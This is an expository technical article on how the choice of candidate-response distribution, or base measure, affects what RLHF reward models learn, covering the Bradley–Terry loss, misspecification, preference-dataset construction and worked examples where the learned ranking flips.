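# How the implicit base measure over possible responses shapes what reward models learn

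## Reward models and the distribution they are fitted on

A reward model is a function that gives each response to a prompt a single number. Developers of language models use it as a stand-in for human judgment. They fit it to people's comparisons of responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used it to make a model continue stories in a positive tone and summarize articles. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applied it to the much wider range of requests that customers send to a general assistant.

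The people who compare responses see only a tiny sample of those a language model could give. Someone chose where that sample comes from, often without recording it, and the choice can change what the reward model learns.

### Policies, comparisons and the Bradley–Terry loss

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including a special token that ends the response. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a fixed prompt $x$, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over strings $y$, called a policy in reinforcement learning and written $\pi(y \mid x)$. In principle, some of the probability could go to text that never ends, but Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) proved in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization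 of Tight Language Models* that this cannot happen with Transformers, the architecture behind most modern language models.

A comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the one that a rater preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that its information might be out of date, and the rater preferred GPT-4's answer. Raters find it easier to choose between responses than to grade them. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people had trouble giving consistent, fine-grained absolute scores.

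To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one point higher than the other's has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two points higher has an 88% chance. Most preference tuning of language models uses reward models of this kind, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

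Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For one comparison with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the logistic loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner one point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner one point below, in which case training pushes the two scores towards the right order. Training minimizes the average of this loss over the dataset, so a pair that appears a hundred times counts a hundred times as much as a pair that appears once. The choice of responses affects the learned reward through this average.

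Because the loss contains only differences between rewards, adding five points to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the loss. The added constant can be different for every prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that equivalent functions lead to the same best policy under the usual training objective (described below). The constant therefore does not affect the ideal result of training, but it does mean that a raw score of 3 has no meaning on its own and cannot be compared with a 2 on another prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also cautions that scores away from the labeled data are extrapolations that no rater has checked.

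### What a base measure is

A base measure is a weighting over possible responses, used to define an average, a density or a ratio. People seldom mention the weighting, but these quantities are undefined without one.

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example returns to the South African question and assumes that only three responses are possible. The table gives invented rewards, with the free constant set so that the learned and true rewards agree on the first response. The last two columns give the probability of each response under two imaginary language models, one newer and one older.

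| Response | Learned reward | True reward | Error | Newer model | Older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaphosa, with a warning about dates | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| "Cyril Ramaphosa" | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| "Jacob Zuma" | 1 | −3 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The reward model's average error is 0.35 when weighted by the newer model's probabilities and 3.35, nearly ten times as large, when weighted by the older model's. The reward model and its three errors are the same in both cases. A developer could reasonably be satisfied with this reward model for training the newer model, but not for training the older one.

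A density is an amount of probability per unit, and the base measure is that unit. The newer model gives "Jacob Zuma" a probability of 0.05. Its density there is 0.15 relative to an equal weighting of the three responses (one third each), and 0.0625 relative to the older model. A log ratio is the logarithm of such a density, so it changes from −1.90 to −2.77. If each response counts as one unit, the density is the plain probability, 0.05. That is also a base measure, but it is easy to overlook because the division by one doesn't appear in the formula.

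The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the log ratio between two distributions, with the average taken under the first of them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The divergence from the newer model to the older one is 2.08 nats. The divergence from the newer model to the equal weighting is 0.49 nats, but it is 0.61 nats in the other direction, so the order of the distributions matters.

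Developers who fix the zero of the reward scale need a base measure to do it. They can choose an anchor distribution and require the average reward under it to equal a set value, a general method that *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes for the related problem of inferring rewards from behavior. If the anchor weights every action equally and the set value is zero, the rewards sum to zero. RLHF developers have used different anchors. Ziegler and colleagues gave the reward a mean of zero over outputs of the original language model, while *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* set the zero at the mean score of demonstrations that its labelers had written. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a variant called reward centering, which subtracts a running mean, so the zero changes with the responses included in that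 mean. In the table, centering on the newer model subtracts 2.75 from every learned reward and leaves "Jacob Zuma" at −1.75, while centering on the older model subtracts 1.25 and leaves it at −0.25. The differences between the responses' rewards stay the same in both cases.

### Why equal weight on every string does not help

Weighting every response equally avoids having to choose a base measure when there are only three responses. When the responses include all possible strings, equal weighting fails for a mathematical reason, and fixing that still leaves a practical problem.

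Responses have no maximum length, so there are infinitely many of them. Du and colleagues set out the standard requirements that probabilities total 1 and that the probability of any collection of distinct strings, even an infinite one, equal the sum of their individual probabilities. No equal weighting meets both requirements, because the total would be infinite if every string had the same positive probability, however small, and zero if every string had probability zero. Counting every string as one unit is still a valid base measure for densities and log probabilities, but it doesn't define an average over all strings.

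Capping the length of responses makes their number finite, so each can be given equal probability, but the resulting distribution is still useless. In the story task of Ziegler and colleagues, the model had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and wrote continuations of 24 tokens, which allows about $10^{113}$ different strings. Drawing one uniformly means picking each token at random from the whole vocabulary, which produces unrelated word fragments. Including shorter strings changes little, since all but about one in 50,000 strings have the maximum length. An average error under this distribution would describe how a reward model scores gibberish at the length limit. Raters could not sensibly compare such strings, and no policy that anyone wants to train would produce them.

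Weighting responses equally also requires first deciding what counts as one response, since changing the punctuation makes a new string. Some unequal weighting is therefore unavoidable, and in practice it nearly always comes from a language model.

### Four distributions

Preference training involves at least four distributions over responses, which are easy to confuse because several of them can come from the same language model.

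The candidate distribution, written $\mu$, is the distribution that the responses shown for comparison are drawn from. It may be a single model, a mixture of models, or a mixture of models and human writers.

The comparison distribution gives how often each unordered pair of responses is compared, regardless of which wins. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines it formally, with the prompt included. When a pipeline draws both responses independently from $\mu$ and discards identical pairs, each remaining pair's probability is proportional to the product of its two responses' probabilities under $\mu$. If the newer model in the table supplies the candidates, the two draws are identical about two thirds of the time. Of the remaining pairs, 72% pair the cautious answer with the bare name "Cyril Ramaphosa", 24% pair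 the cautious answer with "Jacob Zuma", and 4% pair the two bare names. If the older model supplies the candidates, 4% pair the cautious answer with "Cyril Ramaphosa", 24% pair it with "Jacob Zuma", and 72% pair the two bare names. If a pipeline picks its pairs deliberately, for example by matching a response expected to be good with one expected to be bad, the candidate distribution alone no longer determines which pairs the raters see.

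The target distribution is the distribution of responses on which the reward model has to be accurate. It is usually the distribution of the policy being trained, which changes during training, but it can also be a fixed test set. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes the base distribution that generates the candidates from the target test distribution that determines which comparisons matter.

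The reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a fixed policy from which training discourages departure. The usual objective, as Rafailov and colleagues write it, is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

averaged over prompts, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They give as one reason for the penalty that it keeps the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. That argument needs the reference policy to resemble the candidate distribution. Nothing in the formula guarantees it.

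In the simplest version of the early procedure that Ziegler and colleagues used, one pretrained model generated all the candidate responses, set the zero point of the reward, served as the starting point for the new policy and acted as the reference policy in the penalty. The model that wrote the responses in a public preference dataset may not be available, so a different model may have to serve as the reference policy. For that case, Rafailov and colleagues trained a substitute on the preferred responses, which brings it closer to the missing model but doesn't make the two the same.

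### How the choice can matter

The differences between these distributions matter under two conditions. One is misspecification, which means that no reward function in the model class reproduces the true preference probabilities. The class may be too simple to represent something raters care about, or the Bradley–Terry assumption, which requires more than a consistent ranking, may be wrong. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give the example of raters who prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. Bradley–Terry then requires them to prefer A to C about 78% of the time. If the real figure is 65%, the ranking is still consistent, but no scores for the three responses reproduce all three probabilities. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a general test using log odds, the logarithm of the probability of preferring one response divided by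 the probability of preferring the other. Exact scores exist only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons, and here the loop from A to B to C and back to A sums to 0.63. Training can then only approximate the preferences, and *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) points out that the approximation depends on the distribution of responses in the data.

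The other condition is covariate shift, in which the inputs are distributed differently in training and in use, but the rule that links an input to its label stays the same. This can happen when raters' preferences stay the same but the policy learns to write responses that no rater has compared. Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2019 that a policy far from the original model would expose the reward model to a large shift, and they tested collecting new comparisons during training as a remedy.

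Zhang and Ranganath divide the creation of a preference dataset into a distribution of prompts, a generator for each of the two responses, and the raters' choices. They treat everything except the raters' choices as specified by the user. If the reward model is misspecified, the distribution the user chooses can affect what the model learns even with unlimited data. With limited data, it also determines where in the response space the model has to extrapolate. Developers can correct a poor choice afterward by reweighting the old comparisons by the ratio of target to training probability, adjusting for near-duplicates, or collecting new comparisons where the old ones are sparse.

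## Finding every response distribution in a pipeline and who chose it

A preference dataset usually contains prompts, responses and labels but doesn't specify the distribution of candidate responses, so anyone who inherits one has to reconstruct that distribution from the steps that produced the data. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separates the distribution of response pairs from those of prompts and labels, as Zhang and Ranganath do. One person rarely chooses the distribution of response pairs. A data team may take prompts from users, responses from other companies' models and a filter from an earlier reward model, and each of these changes which pairs end up in the data. Developers introduce more response distributions after labeling, when they weight the pairs, train a policy and test the reward model. The table shows who usually makes these decisions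 for public research datasets.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | Usually documented? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt source | Data team, or the raters and users who write prompts | Yes |
| Generating models | Data team, limited to models it can run or pay for | Yes, but merging datasets can lose the record |
| Temperature and added instructions | Engineers who run the sampling | Unevenly |
| Filtering | Data team, often through a language model or an earlier reward model | The rules are, but seldom their effect on the mix of responses |
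| Pair selection | Data team, or a later user of the dataset | Yes, though versions of one dataset can differ |
| Weight of each pair | Whoever trains the reward model, usually by default | Seldom |
| Reference policy | Whoever trains the policy, often by taking an earlier checkpoint | Yes |
| Evaluation set | Benchmark authors | Yes |

Commercial developers publish much less. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, Lambert calls the collection of human comparisons one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, no open model had come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

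### Decisions before the label

The prompt source matters because raters judge each response as an answer to its prompt. Movva and colleagues found a case of this in Community Alignment, a multilingual preference dataset from researchers at Meta. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points, although three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Examples from the dataset suggested that this happened because sustainability had little to do with the prompts. A reward model trained on this data could penalize the topic even when a user asks about it.

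Raters sometimes influence which model writes the responses, too. In PRISM, 21 models supplied the candidates for the first turn of each conversation. The model that the rater preferred then wrote all the candidates for later turns, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Community Alignment.

Sampling temperature is a number that sharpens or flattens a model's next-token probabilities before each draw. A temperature of 1 leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures make likely tokens likelier. If a model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.94 and 0.06. A dataset sampled at 0.5 therefore has a different candidate distribution from the policy it is named after. Adding an instruction to the system prompt, the text that tells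 a model how to behave, also changes the distribution.

Pair selection can then discard much of the variety in the generated responses. One common rule scores four responses and pairs the best with a random one of the other three. Four responses allow six pairs, but this rule never uses the three that leave out the best response, so the reward model gets no direct evidence about how a mediocre response compares with a terrible one.

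In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the rule for picking response pairs. They kept the same prompts and the same pool of 30 generating models, varied the rule, and trained a reward model on each resulting dataset. They then tested the reward models on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Among the rules that relied on the same language-model judge for labels, accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.63, with 0.57 for random pairs. The worst rule tended to pair two strong responses, and the best was designed to pick pairs with a large gap in quality. The spread is well above the 0.02 difference that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant on this benchmark.

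### Decisions after the label

Most training scripts weight every pair equally. This is a choice, though an easy one to overlook, and it gives a prompt with six pairs six times the influence of a prompt with one.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) changed only the weights on the pairs in an existing dataset, Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, and retrained a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on test items where the worse response was longer or more heavily formatted, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the better response was. Overall accuracy barely changed. These results are good evidence that weights alone can change what a reward model rewards. However, Wang and colleagues derived the weights from losses on the same benchmark they tested on, so the results don't reliably show how well the method would do on a fresh test.

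The reference policy is often the checkpoint (a saved version of a model) where training starts, even when other models wrote the compared responses. For example, Melikidze and colleagues fine-tuned one model from the Allen Institute for AI on responses from their pool of 30 models.

Benchmark authors choose another response distribution, usually without a particular policy in mind. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from real users' conversations with chatbots. The responses come from 20 models or from human writers. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four. Malik and colleagues produced some of the bad responses deliberately, by telling a model to make subtle factual errors or by having it answer a slightly altered prompt. This makes the test demanding, but a reward model's score depends on a mix of responses that no deployed policy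 would produce.

### Three ways to build a dataset

The simplest design samples every candidate independently from one model. Zhang and colleagues built such a dataset for an experiment by giving the PRISM prompts to Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct at temperature one. The Community Alignment dataset also uses one model, but its candidates are not independent. For the first turn of each conversation, the model wrote three responses together, following an instruction to make them diverse, and a default Llama response was the fourth. A data-labeling platform paid 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India $28 to $90 an hour to compare the responses. They made 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people rated the same responses, so researchers can see where raters disagree. Most preference datasets have only one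 rater per prompt.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2023) took 63,967 instructions from six datasets and drew four models at random to answer each one, from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 down to the small Alpaca-7B. This gave 255,864 responses and 340,025 pairs. Each response also had a randomly drawn principle in its system prompt, such as one about honesty. The pool included several sizes of the same model family so that one writing style would appear at different levels of quality, which makes it harder for a reward model to judge quality by style.

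Each model in UltraFeedback had an equal chance of being picked to respond, but ten of the 17 belong to the LLaMA family, so that family wrote about 59% of the responses. GPT-4 also scored all the responses, including its own. Cui and colleagues used it because collecting human comparisons at this scale would have been too slow and expensive. Later users of the dataset often keep only one pair per instruction, chosen by the best-against-random rule. Two teams that both report training on UltraFeedback can therefore have different comparison distributions.

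Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. According to the sources' own descriptions, over 99% of the pairs contain prompts or responses written by language models. More than 95% are in English, and information seeking and coding account for 73% of the prompts.

The curation had two stages. In the first, which covered about a million pairs, human annotators checked a small set with the help of search engines and language models. A reward model then predicted their labels. The pipeline fetched up to eight similar pairs for labeling for each pair the model got wrong, but only one for a pair it got right with 90% confidence. The reward model's mistakes therefore determined which topics received more data. The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human annotators.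 It kept a pair only if its label agreed with a reward model trained on the human-checked data, and also with either a group of language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage.

This worked well by the usual measures. In a test on an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, while adding curated pairs helped steadily. But earlier reward models strongly influenced which comparisons the final one was trained on. If a group of people consistently makes choices that differ from those models' predictions, its choices look like labeling errors and are likely to be filtered out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their annotation rules may not fully capture minority preferences, and they lacked the budget to examine the discarded pairs rigorously.

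### What raters cannot express

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. The difference follows from the Bradley–Terry loss. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose the reward includes a term $w f(y)$, where $f(y)$ is 1 for a religious reply and 0 for a secular one. In a comparison of two replies, $y_A$ and $y_B$, this term contributes

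$$w\,\big(f(y_A) - f(y_B)\big)$$

to the reward difference. If both replies are secular, the contribution is zero whatever the value of $w$, and the rater's choice carries no information about it. Recruiting more raters, or more representative ones, doesn't help.

To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and, for each one, chose among a default Llama response and three hand-picked ones, two at opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced. The main analysis used two dimensions from research on global values: traditional versus secular-rational, and survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) versus self-expression. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to classify the responses.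 GPT-4o's accuracy on labeled examples was 80–91%.

People in every country varied widely, while all 21 models gave mostly secular and self-expressive answers in English. The models' range covered only 41% of the American participants' preference scores, and even that overstates the models' coverage, because the least typical model on each dimension set the boundary. On average, four samples from one model included at least one traditional response only 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented response 30% of the time. If the samples were independent and every prompt were alike, 15% would mean that about 4% of single responses were traditional, and only about 8% of random pairs would contrast a traditional response with another kind. Changing the temperature did not reliably help. Asking one model to write four responses representing diverse values raised the 15% to 60% and the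 30% to 53%, even though the instruction named none of the values.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the narrow candidates affected training. They prepared three versions of the PRISM data with the same prompts but different responses: independent samples from one Llama model, the original responses from 21 models, and sets of varied responses that one Llama model generated together. A GPT-4o judge labeled each version as if it were a rater who consistently favored one value. They tried four ways of steering a model with this data, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy itself. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two versions beat their starting models only about as often as chance. Models fine-tuned on the varied responses won around 70–90% of the time.

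Because only the candidates changed, this is strong evidence that candidates can determine which preferences a model learns. The evidence is less direct for reward models, since none of the four methods trained a separate one. The simulated raters were also more consistent than people are, and the same judge scored the results.

Movva and colleagues studied this question using seven existing datasets. They represented the difference between the two responses in each pair as a vector, then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that re-expresses each vector using a few of 32 learned features. They used a language model to describe each feature in words. On average, these features achieved 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over chance in predicting raters' choices.

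The raters for PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instruction, to start conversations about values, yet the datasets measure different things. In PRISM, the paired responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with a sensitive topic. In Community Alignment, they differ more in content, such as whether they offer practical steps or advice about mindset. Movva and colleagues attribute this to the sampling methods. The raters and many of the prompts also differ, so the comparison can't establish the cause, but it is consistent with the controlled experiment.

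Merging datasets also involves choosing whose preferences count. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between models' responses, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, an earlier dataset from Anthropic, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. A reward model trained on both learns a compromise that depends on how many pairs each contributes. Relatively few pairs may be enough to shift it. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on 1,000 LMArena pairs in which voters had rejected a refusal, a reward model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%.

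### Why developers use the latest checkpoint

The common advice is to collect comparisons of responses from the most recent checkpoint of the model being trained. Lambert calls such data "on-policy", using the term loosely to include data from closely related models. Models write differently, so a reward model trained on comparisons of the current policy's responses should score that policy's outputs more reliably during training. There is also a statistical argument for using fresh responses.

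There is less published evidence for this advice than its popularity suggests. Lambert says that the need for on-policy data is not well documented, and points to reports that the developers of early Claude models and Llama 2 went through many rounds of collection and training. Those reports don't show how much worse the models would have been with other responses. Lambert also cites RewardBench 2, which reports that reinforcement learning can go much worse when the reward model and the policy descend from different base models. That finding concerns the reward model's own base model, not who wrote the responses it was trained on. Melikidze and colleagues got good results from their mixed pool, but they did not test it against responses from the policy alone.

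Cost often determines which responses get compared. Lambert describes a small contract for human comparisons as costing about $500,000 and running for six weeks, with data arriving in weekly batches. Vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, so if a new checkpoint turns out badly, the team may have to keep paying for comparisons of responses from a model it has little confidence in. The delivery schedule then partly determines the candidate distribution. Groups with less money have even fewer options. Liu and colleagues first tried to generate new responses to the prompts they had collected, but gave up because it did not scale within their budget. They reasonably reused public responses instead, and the reward models they trained on them outperformed much larger ones.

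Even if a team can afford to use the latest checkpoint, more samples from it will reveal little about who would have preferred a traditional answer if the checkpoint almost never gives one. The first turn of Community Alignment is a sensible compromise, since the default response tests the model's present behavior and the three varied ones test alternatives. A team can also check for missing variation before paying raters, because the method of Movva and colleagues needs only the responses to find out which preferences a dataset can measure.

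## Judging whether the distribution will change the learned reward

New comparisons are expensive, so a team needs to know whether drawing candidate responses from another model would change the reward it learns. Whether it does depends on how well a single score per response can describe the raters' choices, and on how many choices the team has collected.

### When every candidate distribution gives the same reward

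Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the model class contains the true reward function and data are unlimited. Then every candidate distribution with the same support (the set of responses with positive probability) leads to the same learned reward on those responses, apart from an arbitrary constant for each prompt. For example, if one response is truly one point better than another, raters choose it 73% of the time, whether the pair makes up half of the dataset or a millionth of it. Unlimited data are enough to estimate that rate exactly in both cases, and only a one-point difference in reward reproduces it.

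This result doesn't cover responses outside the support. It also requires a chain of comparisons linking any two responses. If raters compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, the data don't determine the difference in reward between A and C. Drawing responses independently from one candidate distribution avoids this problem because every possible pair eventually appears, but using a rule to select pairs may not avoid it.

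The labels must also come from a rule that stays the same when the candidates change. Some pipelines break this requirement by taking every winner from a good model and every loser from a bad one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fits such data perfectly if the two models write independently, and that the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ is the distribution of winners and $p_-$ that of losers. In the South African example, suppose the newer model supplies the winners and the older one the losers. The cautious answer then gets a reward of ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77, and "Cyril Ramaphosa" gets ln(0.15/0.15) = 0. If the losers come instead from a model that gives these two answers probabilities of 0.40 and 0.15, the gap shrinks to 0.69. The learned reward has changed although nobody's opinion has, and the fit is perfect both times.

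### What training minimizes in general

When no reward function reproduces the raters' choices exactly, training settles for the closest one. Pukdee and colleagues show what "closest" means. Write $p$ for the true probability that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$, and $\hat p = \sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))$ for the probability that the reward model predicts. The expected loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = C + Z\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,p \log\frac{p}{\hat p} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p}\,\right]$$

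where the average is over pairs drawn from the comparison distribution, and neither $C$ nor $Z$ depends on the reward model. The bracket is the KL divergence between two coins, one that lands heads with probability $p$ and one with probability $\hat p$.

The proof mostly groups terms. Among all the comparisons of one pair, a share $p$ favor $y$, so their average logistic loss is $-p\log\hat p - (1-p)\log(1-\hat p)$. This equals the entropy of the first coin, which no reward model can change, plus the KL divergence in the bracket. Averaging over pairs, weighted by how often each appears, gives the result.

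Statisticians call this a projection of the true preferences onto the model class. If some reward function in the class matches the true preferences on every pair, that function has zero divergence under any weighting. Otherwise, the learned reward must get some pairs wrong, and the comparison distribution determines how heavily each error counts. Training can leave large errors on rare pairs in order to get frequent pairs nearly right.

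### Ranking by weighted win rate

A simple case shows what this does to the scores. Suppose that the reward model is a table with a separate entry for every response to one prompt, and that the pipeline draws both responses independently from $\mu$. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the entry for $y$ is proportional to

$$\mu(y) \sum_{y'} \mu(y')\,\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(y')) - P(y \succ y')\big]$$

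At the minimum this is zero for every response, so

$$\sum_{y'} \mu(y')\,\sigma(r(y)-r(y')) \;=\; \sum_{y'} \mu(y')\,P(y \succ y')$$

The right side is the weighted win rate, the probability that $y$ beats a random draw from the candidate distribution. The left side is the reward model's prediction of that probability. Munos and colleagues prove the equality in their paper's appendix. Discarding identical pairs doesn't affect the equality, because both sides count a response as beating itself half the time.

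The left side is the same increasing function evaluated at $r(y)$ for each response, so the response with the higher weighted win rate must have the higher reward. Developers often add a penalty on large rewards to ensure that a finite solution exists. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that with such a penalty the observed and fitted win rates differ by an amount proportional to the reward. The penalty shrinks the rewards but doesn't change their order.

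Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) gave the best-known version of this argument in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They proved that preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average success against all the others. Their proof assumes that raters compare uniformly random pairs. Responses sampled from a language model don't satisfy that assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to most RLHF data. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, restated the result with the average taken over the distribution that generated the responses, as did *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). The restated version is the one that matters for developers, because it makes the voting rule depend on which model wrote the responses.

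If a rule selects the pairs, each response's fitted win rate still matches its observed win rate against the responses it was compared with. But different responses are then compared with different opponents, so a higher win rate no longer guarantees a higher reward.

### An example where the order flips

Suppose that raters compare three responses to one prompt, and that 5% of them rank the responses A > B > C, 40% rank them A > C > B, 45% rank them B > A > C, and 10% rank them B > C > A. Each rater always chooses the response they rank higher. A therefore beats B 45% of the time and beats C 90% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time.

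With equal sampling, A's weighted win rate is the average of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.90, which is 0.617. B's is the average of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.60, which is 0.550. If the generator instead produces A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time, B's weighted win rate is higher than A's. The table also gives the rewards that solve the equations above, with C's reward set to zero.

| Response | Win rate, equal sampling | Reward, equal sampling | Win rate, 45/45/10 sampling | Reward, 45/45/10 sampling |
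|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.617 | 1.25 | 0.5175 | 1.07 |
| B | 0.550 | 0.96 | 0.5325 | 1.13 |
| C | 0.333 | 0 | 0.2750 | 0 |

The raters and their opinions are the same in both cases, and the data are unlimited. If C's probability is $c$, A's lead over B is $0.35c - 0.05$, regardless of how the remaining probability is divided between A and B. A therefore ranks first when $c$ is above 1/7, and B when it is below. No rater considers C the best response, but its probability determines whether A or B ranks first. Near-duplicates of C would count toward its probability.

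The errors show that the projection gives more weight to pairs that are compared more often. With equal sampling, the reward model is wrong by 12 percentage points on each of the three pairs. For example, it predicts that A beats B 57% of the time instead of 45%. With the other distribution, 69% of comparisons are between A and B, and the error on that pair falls to 3.5 points, while the errors on the two rarer pairs rise to nearly 16 points. Reweighting the comparisons would likewise shift error between pairs without removing it.

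Selecting which pairs raters compare can change the result even more. If they compare only A with C and B with C, A gets a reward of 2.20 and B gets 0.41, although 55% of raters prefer B to A. The reward model fits every comparison perfectly, so nothing in the data reveals a problem.

Munos and colleagues prove that if the best Bradley–Terry fit under one candidate distribution is wrong about some pair, then another distribution with the same support has a best fit with at least one different reward gap. In their proof, the old fit is wrong about how often $y$ beats $y'$, and a new distribution draws from the old one half the time and produces $y'$ the other half. By the win-rate condition, the old reward model predicts $y$'s win rate against the old distribution correctly. It is wrong about $y$'s win rate against $y'$, so it must also be wrong about $y$'s win rate against the mixture. The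 best fit for the mixture must predict that win rate correctly, so it must be a different reward. The theorem guarantees only that some change of distribution matters. A particular change may have little effect, and the theorem doesn't estimate how large the effect will be.

### When the order cannot change

A reward model can be misspecified without its ranking being at risk. For independently drawn pairs, the gap between two weighted win rates is

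$$\sum_{y'} \mu(y')\,\big[P(A \succ y') - P(B \succ y')\big]$$

If A does at least as well as B against every opponent, this sum cannot be negative, whatever the candidate distribution is. The order can flip only if A does better against some opponent and B does better against another. In the example, B does better in their direct contest and A does better against C.

A condition called strong stochastic transitivity rules out such flips. It requires that if $i$ beats $j$ at least half the time and $j$ beats $k$ at least half the time, then $i$ beats $k$ at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In the example, B beats A 55% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time, so B would have to beat C at least 90% of the time, but it does so only 60% of the time. Majorities still give a consistent ranking of B, A, C, so checking for a consistent majority ranking is not enough to rule out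 a flip.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case in which the learned ranking follows average utility. Suppose each response has an average utility, and each choice adds random noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every response. Under mild conditions, the ranking follows average utility even if Bradley–Terry assumes the wrong shape for the noise. Their theorem assumes uniform pairs, but the sum above extends the conclusion to any candidate distribution, so changing the distribution doesn't change the ranking. The sizes of the reward gaps can still change, which affects training because the KL-penalized objective weighs reward against divergence from the reference policy.

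Even when the condition fails, it may take a large shift in the distribution to reverse the order of two responses. In Zhang and Ranganath's example of a consistent ranking that no scores can reproduce, B does slightly better than A against C, but A keeps its lead over B unless C makes up more than two thirds of the candidates.

### Where misspecification comes from

Disagreement between raters is the most common reason the distribution changes the learned reward, although disagreement alone isn't enough. A 60–40 split between two responses is consistent with Bradley–Terry, which interprets it as a small gap in quality. The distribution can change the learned reward when groups of raters value different things, because a mixture of several Bradley–Terry populations generally isn't a Bradley–Terry population itself. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups, one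 that gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and another that gives them 3, 9 and 4. If the first two responses are equally frequent, raising the third response's probability from 0.02 to 0.04 moves the first response ahead of the second in learned reward. This small change is enough because the first response already wins 49.8% of direct comparisons with the second.

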